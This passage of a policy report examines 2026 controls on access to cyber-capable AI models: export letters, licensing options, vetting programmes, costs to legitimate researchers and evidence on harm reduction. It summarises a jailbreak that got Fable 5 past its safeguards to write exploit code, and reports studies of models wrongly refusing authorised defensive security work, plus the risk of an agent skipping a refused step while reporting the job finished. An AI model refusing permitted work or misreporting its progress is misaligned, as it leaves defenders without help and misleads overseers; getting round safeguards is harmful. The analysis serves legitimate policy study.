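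The auditor can run most of the tests without this material. To check an admission, it needs to know that the identity check succeeded, but it doesn't need a copy of the passport. To check staff access, it needs to know which employee looked, when, and the stated reason, but not what flaw the employee read about. Only the test for false blocks requires many prompts. The auditor can take most of those from projects whose owners have already fixed the flaws, but it should report that this leaves recent work underrepresented.

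When the auditor does need sensitive files, it should read them on the developer's systems and take no copies. Its accounts should be read-only, require a hardware key and expire when the audit ends. But if the auditor takes no copies and someone later disputes the findings, the company under audit will hold the evidence. The auditor can detect changes to that evidence by sealing its working papers on the developer's systems and keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint won't help if the developer deletes the papers, so a third party, such as a bank or a law firm, should hold an encrypted copy and the auditor should hold the decryption key.

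## Deciding what governments should control

An outside auditor can report on how a developer grants access, but the developer still makes the decisions. In June 2026 the US government began making some of those decisions itself, first by invitation and soon afterwards by order.

### The restrictions of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled because, PBS reports, he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. On 2 June he signed a new version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect US government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber skills. Developers can then give the government up to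 30 days with a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the scheme wasn't ready when the first dispute began.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

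Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government's supporters saw the jailbreak as far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model.

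Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own account, but it named the models it compared, so others can repeat the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models don't also pose. The government's case is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", but that another part of the department does such evaluations.

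Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, when a second letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it has more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes some sense, because the government could name every organisation that would get Mythos 5 but did not know who would use Fable 5.

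On the same day, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved the customers one by one, which went beyond anything in the June order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it limited the release at the government's request and objects to making limited releases the long-term default because they keep the best tools from the defenders who need them.

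The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI's wait ended on 9 July, after talks with the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick, according to Quartz (2026). Mythos 5 was still limited to a small set of American organisations at that point. Anthropic was widening access in coordination with the government, so officials kept a say over who could use the model even after the export controls on it had ended.

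### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company, immediately and in private. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers behind this letter. The first allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power does not appear to justify a ban on a Canadian programmer.

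It is also doubtful whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Sending someone a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, probably would be an export. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user only sends and receives text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is not a "release" of technology under the export rules. Commerce could reply that rival laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. Although that can be done, the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

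The department's record supports the essay. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside the rules, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access. That bill would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered remote access. Rozenshtein finds a narrower theory plausible, in which an exploit written by the model counts as controlled technology. That theory could justify blocking particular answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed.

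A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of both parties in Congress also objected. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and what would get the restriction lifted. At the July hearing, which S&P Global (2026) covered, Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said that none had to.

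Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product, since every model has such jailbreaks and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. But it does want Congress to give the government the power to recall products, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The government's part in Anthropic's top tier

Officials still help decide which applicants get Specialized Access, by reviewing them jointly with Anthropic. These applicants want to attack systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks, with the owners' permission.

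Anthropic tells applicants what they must show but reveals almost nothing about the government's side of the review. Its guide doesn't name the agency or give its criteria. It also doesn't say whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise, whether nationality counts, or what the government does with the information in an application. The arrangement may be based on the June order, which invites developers to select trusted partners with the government. However, the order concerns early access to new models, and Specialized Access is a permanent tier, so the arrangement may rest only on Anthropic's agreement.

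Some of this secrecy is justified. If an informant tells the government that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, the government can't explain why it refused the application without endangering the informant. But this only justifies hiding the evidence in a particular case. Publishing the general grounds for refusal would endanger nobody, and without them a rejected company can only guess what to change before it reapplies.

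Published grounds for refusal would also protect Anthropic's customers from political disputes. O'Brien reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Anthropic was suing over the declaration. Applicants should be able to check that they aren't being refused because of that dispute. The government could name the reviewing agency, publish how many applicants it rejects on each ground, and let someone outside that agency hear appeals.

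### What happened when governments controlled hacking tools

Governments have tried to control hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. Each country puts the agreed list into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". They defined this as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections, and either takes or changes data or makes the computer run someone else's instructions. The entry restricted the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

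Security researchers objected most to the part about technology, because it covered explanations of how to break into a product, which researchers send to the manufacturer. On a strict reading, someone in Berlin needed an export licence before emailing a working exploit to a company in California. An American company might have needed one to discuss the exploit with its foreign employees. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and shelved the proposal. HP dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complexity.

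In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The US rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. They let companies export these tools to most countries without a licence, unless the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use them on a system without its owner's permission.

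The entry was of some use. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, so the company needed separate approval for each sale outside the EU. Licensing worked reasonably well in this case because the government knew the seller and the product had few uses apart from breaking into devices.

Two lessons carry over to hosted AI models. First, a rule based on techniques also restricts defenders, so it should include exemptions for them from the start. Second, a law should leave the list of restricted capabilities to a regulator that can update it every few months, because correcting one definition took four years, while models took only eight months in 2026 to get from the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network to its hardest range.

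The entry's wording doesn't fit AI models well. It covers products "specially designed or modified" for intrusion, which might describe GPT‑6 Cyber but probably not a general model that is also good at hacking. A government loses control of a hacking tool once the buyer has a copy, so it has to decide correctly before the sale. By contrast, the developer of a hosted model (though not an open-weight one) can watch how a customer uses it and cut the customer off in minutes, which makes it safer to approve a doubtful applicant on limited terms.

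The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in 2024, deals with the market for commercial hacking tools, including the governments that buy them. In April 2025 more than 20 countries backed its code of practice for states. Under the code, states should regulate the companies that sell such tools and keep their own use lawful, necessary and under independent oversight. The code isn't binding, and Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies are based, was not among the first to back it. Missing countries are less of a problem for controls on the most capable hosted models, because a few American companies run them. But the code also covers governments' own use, which is just as relevant to these models and which the US rules of 2026 largely leave out.

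### Five ways to control access by law or agreement

Governments have five main options, which they can combine:

| Option | Who decides on access | What a developer risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The developer | Bad publicity, or a stricter rule later | The June order and the September accord |
| Legal duty to verify users | The developer, under rules set by law | Fines | Identity checks by banks |
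| Licensing of users | A public body | Penalties for serving unlicensed users | Singapore's licences for penetration testing firms |
| Licensing of models | A regulator, before release | Losing the right to release the model | Approval of new medicines |
| Export control | The Commerce Department | Criminal and civil penalties | The letter of 12 June |

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that the parties can change them quickly, but a company can refuse to make them. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next developer didn't come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Relying on those tools addresses the risk of refusal but makes the scheme much less voluntary. Developers also have to guess what standard they must meet. The White House completed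 its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The September accord may not stay voluntary either, as the government is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April, also relies mainly on cooperation. TechInformed summarises its five parts as access for defenders, coordination between government and industry, security for the models themselves, visibility into how people use them, and protection for consumers. The plan would extend Trusted Access to all levels of government, to companies that protect large numbers of users, and to smaller operators of critical infrastructure.

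OpenAI mainly argues that limiting these models to a few approved partners leaves most defenders without help while attackers carry on. In its plan, quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), the company says criminal groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". That is a good reason to give a water utility better tools, but a weaker one for wide access to the most capable models, because the same criminals could do more harm with those. OpenAI can reply that it would verify users first, but under its plan the company that sells the access also judges who deserves it.

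A legal duty to verify users would hold every developer to a minimum standard. The best argument for it is that malicious applicants look for the weakest check. If two developers screen carefully and a third with a similar model doesn't, the careful two mostly inconvenience their honest customers. The duty wouldn't reach open-weight models or developers abroad, and a genuine passport doesn't show what its owner intends. But it would still give defenders more time while the strongest models are hosted, and it would help investigators find whoever misused one. It would also add fairly little burden if it covered only offensive work, since OpenAI and Anthropic already verify users who do that work.

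Licensing users would give a public body the decision about who gets access. A government can check criminal records and intelligence that no AI company can see. Like an independent accreditor, it could also hear appeals and withdraw access to every model at once. The number of staff required would depend on who needs a licence. At ten hours per applicant, licensing OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces would take about 11 full-time staff. The UK security industry alone has nearly 70,000 people, and licensing all of them individually would take about 80 staff even at two hours each.

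The main danger is that officials would set requirements that only large, well-connected firms could meet. The UK's plan for a research defence, which would cover about 300 of those 70,000 people, shows this can happen. A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring licences only for offensive work and accepting proof of skill from people without expensive accreditation.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before releasing a model. The case for licensing is strongest with open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. The developer also doesn't bear most of the harm from a bad release, so it has too little reason to wait. But a review delays defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a 30-day wait before even trusted partners get a model could use up between 8% and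 16% of their head start. Riegler and colleagues argue that the harness can matter as much as the model, so regulators might also measure the wrong thing. Supporters can reply that the review could have a fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model, and that trusted defenders could use it in the meantime.

The June order expressly avoids licensing, but the 20 customers of GPT‑5.6 Sol still needed the government's approval. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to block and restore models, Congress will have to set standards and a process. An emergency power with strict limits would probably be better than requiring permission for every release. The government could block a model immediately but would have to give written reasons, and the block would expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend the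 order before a judge by June 26.

Export control is attractive in an emergency mainly because it already exists and can take effect within hours. The R Street Institute objects that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are for shipments of machines. This objection is good for open-weight models but less convincing for hosted ones, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic cut off users worldwide in one evening.

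The bigger problem is that nationality is a poor guide to risk. An export rule based on it would let an American criminal use Fable 5 but not a Japanese hospital. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because many companies build models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that these companies might have to sort their own employees and automated tools by nationality too. A developer could now sort applicants by nationality if they have shown a passport, but ordinary users and most members of an approved team haven't shown one. Export control makes more sense for the weights, because a copy would give a foreign government permanent use of the model without filters or monitoring.

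Of these options, a legal duty to verify users who do offensive work, combined with the emergency power and export controls on weights, looks the most useful. The duty would build on checks that developers already do and leave officials fewer chances to favour particular companies.

### Access across borders

The June order treated allies and adversaries alike. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but its British staff were foreign nationals and lost access along with everyone else. Project Glasswing had been expanding to organisations in more than 15 countries, but when access to Mythos 5 was restored, American organisations got it first. A French engineer could use it at a listed American bank but not at a French hospital.

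Favouring domestic defenders also leaves some domestic users exposed, because American companies run software that people in other countries maintain. If a maintainer in Poland can't search their own code for vulnerabilities, its American users are at risk too. The US government could agree with its allies to recognise one another's vetting. A British grid operator would then apply to a British agency, and the developer would accept the result. The operator would also not have to give details of its weak points to a foreign government, as it may have to now when it applies for Specialized Access. However, each country would have to trust the others' vetting, and a spy approved by the least careful country would be approved in all of them. Independent researchers in countries outside the agreement would have no agency to apply to.

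Some government users may want the models for attack. The NSA is the clearest case, because it looks for flaws to use against foreign targets. Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models are "covered", rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The choice is defensible on technical grounds, because the NSA has people who understand cyber attacks. But it means an agency that may want to use a model itself also helps decide who else gets that model early.

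The order requires protections for the models that developers share, including limits on their "use", but it doesn't expressly forbid agencies from attacking anyone with them. An agency with 30 days' early access could find flaws in widely used software and keep them secret. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with help from the NSA, to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws. Anthropic has promised to take part. US agencies have for years had a formal process for weighing whether to report a flaw or keep it secret, but that process suits occasional discoveries better than a model that finds thousands of flaws.

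Developers can set their own terms for government access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI wasn't yet offering GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to US agencies. Two weeks later OpenAI promised in its action plan to give access to governments "at every level", and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that this includes access for national security missions. Those missions could involve attack as well as defence, so the access agreement should specify which uses it permits.

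The simplest rule for early access would let agencies use the model only for testing and defence, and require them to report every flaw they find to whoever can fix it. Companies share these models early so that defenders can repair software first, and they would have good reason to stop if an agency used that time to prepare attacks. Intelligence agencies would object that they'd lose a valuable source of secret flaws while their rivals kept theirs, but an agency that wants a model for offensive operations should have to ask for it openly, under a separate agreement with its own oversight. Either rule would be difficult to enforce, because an agency will probably want to run the model on classified systems where the developer can't see how it is used.

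## Limiting the cost to legitimate research

Companies and governments aim these controls at attackers, but the controls affect honest researchers far more often because most applicants are honest. The paperwork may delay a bank with a security team and a lawyer by a few days, but some individuals and small firms can't get access at all.

### Who pays

Neither company lets individuals rise above the defensive tier, however good their record. This causes problems for bug bounty hunters near the end of a job, because Anthropic's Defense Access covers validating a flaw but not developing exploits, and it is often hard to validate a flaw without developing an exploit. SecurityLab's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026), an article on a Russian news site, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, on this point. A suspected flaw may be unreachable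 in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and the usual way to find out is to try to exploit it.

A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access, but without accreditation or recent CVE credit it needs at least two certified testers and must have been registered for at least a year. A consultant who works alone can't qualify this way, whatever certificates they hold, and neither can a firm less than a year old, however experienced its staff.

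The rules don't fit academics well. Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations, but its evidence list for Red Team Access describes only in-house red teams, testing firms and government red teams, which leaves out research groups that study how exploits work. Academics also need others to be able to repeat their experiments, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists irreproducible results among the drawbacks of closed models. Even approved researchers can lose access to the model they are studying. OpenAI will remove GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after the first preview, while a doctoral project takes years.

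Open-source maintainers qualify for the defensive tiers as individuals, so their problem is mostly money and time. They need a paid plan to look for flaws in software they give away, and OpenAI also requires a hardware key.

Location can exclude legitimate researchers before anyone reviews their work. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak isn't available. Criminals in those regions can still download open-weight models without approval.

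Data retention makes it hard for security testing firms to use hosted models for clients who need secrecy. Anthropic lets some organisations work without retention, but only on their own systems, so a testing firm can't use that exemption for a client who forbids outside storage. Some companies keep sensitive work off hosted models. At Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed flaws, technical director Paolo Stagno's colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and search for flaws on their own machines, according to SecurityLab. A leak could cost them a lot, since a single flaw can be worth millions of dollars. An AI developer might not want a company that trades in flaws as a customer anyway, because it can't know what the buyers do with them.

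### Waiting for a decision

Anthropic publishes targets for its reviews:

| Application | Target |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | None |
| Managed service or constrained product | About one week |
| New application after a rejection | Allowed after seven days |

A small firm that wants to test clients' systems needs both Red Team Access and approval as a managed service, which takes about three weeks if Anthropic meets its targets. If Anthropic rejects the first application after two weeks, the firm must wait another week before reapplying, which brings the total to about six weeks. Applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, so attaching the wrong document could delay a firm as long as having no evidence. A firm bidding for a job that starts next month therefore can't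 safely promise to use Claude.

Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. This lets an in-house team get on with defensive work during the wait, but it doesn't help a firm whose only business is penetration testing.

### The Daybreak Blue revocations

In August 2026 some of OpenAI's approved users suddenly lost their access. TechCrunch reported on five affected researchers outside the United States and Europe. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked those affected to reapply.

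Users of OpenAI's forum described the same thing. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one person reported passing verification on 11 August and losing access on 19 August. OpenAI posted a notice that a "limited set of users" would have to verify again. Several people who tried said they failed a check they had passed before, and two said the site blocked further attempts after the third.

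In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing access after having been approved for more than a month. Support agreed that OpenAI's error had caused the loss and told the user to reapply. When the new application failed, support said that it couldn't restore the old approval and that the rejection was a "definitive eligibility result".

OpenAI has since apologised. It says on its help page that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This wording suggests the fault may have let in people who didn't meet the rules, which would explain why some of them failed the second time. Daybreak's regional limits might explain why TechCrunch's five researchers were all outside the US and Europe. In its notices, OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation or said how many people lost access or got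 it back. Nobody in the two threads reported getting back in, although people who did would have had less reason to post.

If OpenAI had approved people by mistake, it had good reason to check them again but little reason to cut off their access before doing so. In OpenAI's August test, Blue had hardly changed how GPT‑5.6 Sol responded to advanced requests. Blue makes more difference to ordinary defensive requests, but those are less dangerous. OpenAI could have given accounts with no sign of misuse two more weeks of access so that the researchers could finish their work.

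### Measured blocks and complaints

People apply to these programmes because ordinary models refuse some legitimate security work. There are many complaints about this and few measurements.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of mistaken refusals. It uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the students had permission for their work, so every refusal was a mistake. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT‑4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

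The models refused most often on some of the most useful tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to an attack and none about analysing logs.

The models refused more often when students said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that included a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Students may have been more likely to mention permission when asking for something risky, so the researchers rewrote those prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse.

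Some of the study's most striking figures are based on few prompts. Campbell and colleagues emphasise that the models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other prompts. Judging from the published percentages, only about 120 prompts contained such words, and they produced about 36 of the 291 refusals. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both a risky word and a claim of authorisation, seems to come from about ten prompts.

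So risky words can't explain most of the refusals, and another of the study's tests supports this. The researchers tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on risky words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, while those based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models were apparently reacting to the subject, which defenders can't avoid by choosing politer words.

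The 12.2% figure isn't an estimate for current models. It may also include some partly useful answers, because the study counted vague answers as refusals and used stock phrases to find them. But refusals would disrupt an automated defender's work more than they did the students', because a student can rephrase a refused question, while an agent may skip the step and report that the job is finished.

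There are only partial measurements for newer models. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI kept for vetted users, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in the August test, so those users could expect no useful answer to roughly two in five requests of this kind. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber reduced that to one in twenty. Neither figure measures how often the models refuse requests in everyday work.

Outsiders also ran general tests on Fable 5 after its release in June. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% because of its safeguards. On a test for agents, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards redirected to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards redirected about 15% of the tasks.

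These tests don't isolate security work, and the biology filters probably caused many of the blocks on the science questions. Anthropic later retuned those filters, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that they now allow many more harmless requests because the classifier is better at distinguishing them from harmful ones. A developer can therefore reduce some false blocks without accepting more risk. In June, however, Anthropic's fix for the Amazon jailbreak made the cyber filters flag more harmless coding requests.

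The complaints don't establish how often models refuse legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates, but gave no figure. Researchers cited by SecurityLab said the same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task. Others were not much bothered, because they use AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools.

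Counting refusals would help show how much these controls hinder legitimate research. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to track how often models refuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish refusal rates for approved users in each tier, and customers could compare those rates with their own.

Some false blocks come from incorrect settings. With GPT‑6.1 Terra, for example, a program has to state the customer's Daybreak tier in each request, and an approved tester who leaves this out gets the same safeguards as the public. This can waste testers' time, but the design is sound because the setting works only for accounts that OpenAI has approved, whereas anyone can type a claim of authorisation into a prompt.

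### The power to choose

Wrongly blocking legitimate work is a nuisance for people who eventually get access. A more serious objection to these controls is that a few companies now decide who may use the best tools for advanced security research and which defenders get them first.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes how competitive advantage in security used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, a process that favours companies that already have contacts there.

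An early advantage can also grow. A firm with a better model finds more flaws, and each one may earn it a CVE credit that helps it qualify for Red Team Access. Competitors without that model find flaws more slowly and may lose clients to the firm that has it.

Anthropic's first partners had a head start of almost six months over independent researchers. The partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, while independent researchers couldn't get a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program until 6 October. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which sets out the differential-access framework, suggests that more defenders could get access over time as others repair existing flaws. This has happened, but each new model starts another period of restricted access. In September OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, according to Axios' *OpenAI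 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The developers reply that broad access would also help attackers, and Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research teams, acknowledged to Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that this might divert some legitimate security work to another model. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* included a similar warning in February.

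OpenAI seems less comfortable with choosing who gets access, though it too was giving its new model first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", Axios reported.

The developers' reply is a good argument for restricting access. Without restrictions, anybody could try to repeat what GPT‑6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy for $168. But the reply doesn't settle who should decide who gets access, or whether they should have to explain their decisions.

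The reply is also weaker for capabilities that open-weight models already have. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argues in SecurityLab's article that the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. When a researcher switches, the developer can no longer monitor the work.

### What each remedy would cost in security

Telling rejected applicants why they were refused and letting them appeal is among the easiest remedies. Some reasons can show a malicious applicant what to fix, but many are useless to an attacker, such as an expired passport or a certificate in the wrong name. The developer can give these in full and withhold only the signs it uses to detect fraud.

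Someone also needs the authority to reverse mistaken rejections, which OpenAI's support staff don't have. An impostor might persuade a reviewer to reverse a correct rejection, so reviewers should work from documents instead of phone calls, and a second person should approve each reversal. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, two people spending 20 minutes each on all 585 rejections would need 390 hours, or about ten weeks of work for one person.

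Free scanning for open-source projects also adds little risk, because anyone can already read the code. The developer can ask applicants to prove they control the project, so an attacker doesn't get a free list of its flaws. OpenAI takes requests from maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure operators through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though it doesn't guarantee funding or access. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also founded Patch the Planet, which helps widely used open-source projects.

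Anthropic's $35 million fund starts with a few large grants to organisations, so a volunteer who maintains one small library will probably have to wait. The fund pays in Claude credits, which cover scans and draft patches but not the time someone must spend reviewing every patch. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, about a ninth as much. More money for repairs would reduce the main danger of free scanning, which is a growing list of flaws that nobody has time to fix.

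Output-only tools help organisations that have no security team. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved partners can build its models into their products and services. The security risk is fairly low because a vetted company controls the model. But the partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, so this approach gives large companies another advantage over small ones. It also doesn't help researchers who need to direct the model themselves.

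Sponsorship would help those researchers more. A university could vouch for a doctoral student, and a bounty platform could vouch for someone with years of valid reports and no complaints. That record is better evidence of trustworthiness than a passport. A sponsor might check less carefully than the developer would, especially if it earns money from the people it vouches for. The developer could limit how many people each sponsor can vouch for and end the arrangement if the sponsor ignores misuse. The developer should also require a record of serious findings over at least a year, since AI has made it easy to collect minor ones.

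Portable accreditation would save a small firm from applying repeatedly, but it could also let one impostor into several programmes, so developers would need to share withdrawals quickly. Sharing withdrawals would also spread mistakes. If every developer had copied OpenAI's revocations in August, the affected researchers would have lost all their tools on the same day. When one company withdraws access, the others should therefore review the account, and suspend it automatically only if there is evidence of misuse.

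Academics could use the strongest capabilities in supervised test environments. The developer or a university would run the model alongside copies of the target software, record everything and inspect anything taken out. It could also keep old models available so that others could repeat experiments. Where the law allows, researchers in unsupported countries could use the environment too, because the supervisor could watch their work directly.

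A supervised test environment would be expensive, and the AI Security Institute's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a test network can leak. A researcher could also remember an exploit and write it down later, so the supervisor would still have to vet people and avoid using unfixed flaws in widely used software. The environment would do little for clients who need secrecy, because somebody else would be watching. For them, it would be better to let the testing firm keep the records on its own storage, as long as the developer still receives the alerts.

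## Judging whether the controls reduce harm

The argument for these controls is that restricting a model delays attackers while defenders use it to fix more flaws than they otherwise would. Four things have to be true for this to work:

- Attackers can't easily get the restricted model.
- The models they can get are clearly worse.
- Defenders with access find flaws they would otherwise have missed.
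- Owners repair those flaws, and users install the repairs, before attackers catch up.

There is plenty of evidence about what defenders find, less about what they repair, and almost none about attacks that the controls prevented.

### What Project Glasswing found

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, had been rated high or critical by then.

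The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean at least roughly 650,000 flaws. That estimate is too high if the surveyed partners were the ones who used the model most.

A large number of findings doesn't show that the restricted model was necessary, since a public model might have found many of the same flaws. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

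In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Schneier disputes that Mythos is better at this work than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge. The Firefox result compares two Anthropic models and leaves out the best public model from a rival, so it doesn't refute Schneier.

### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Neither Reuters nor The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Anthropic does publish a ledger of what its own scans find in open-source projects. The table below uses figures from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit. The number of fixes for May comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

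| | May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
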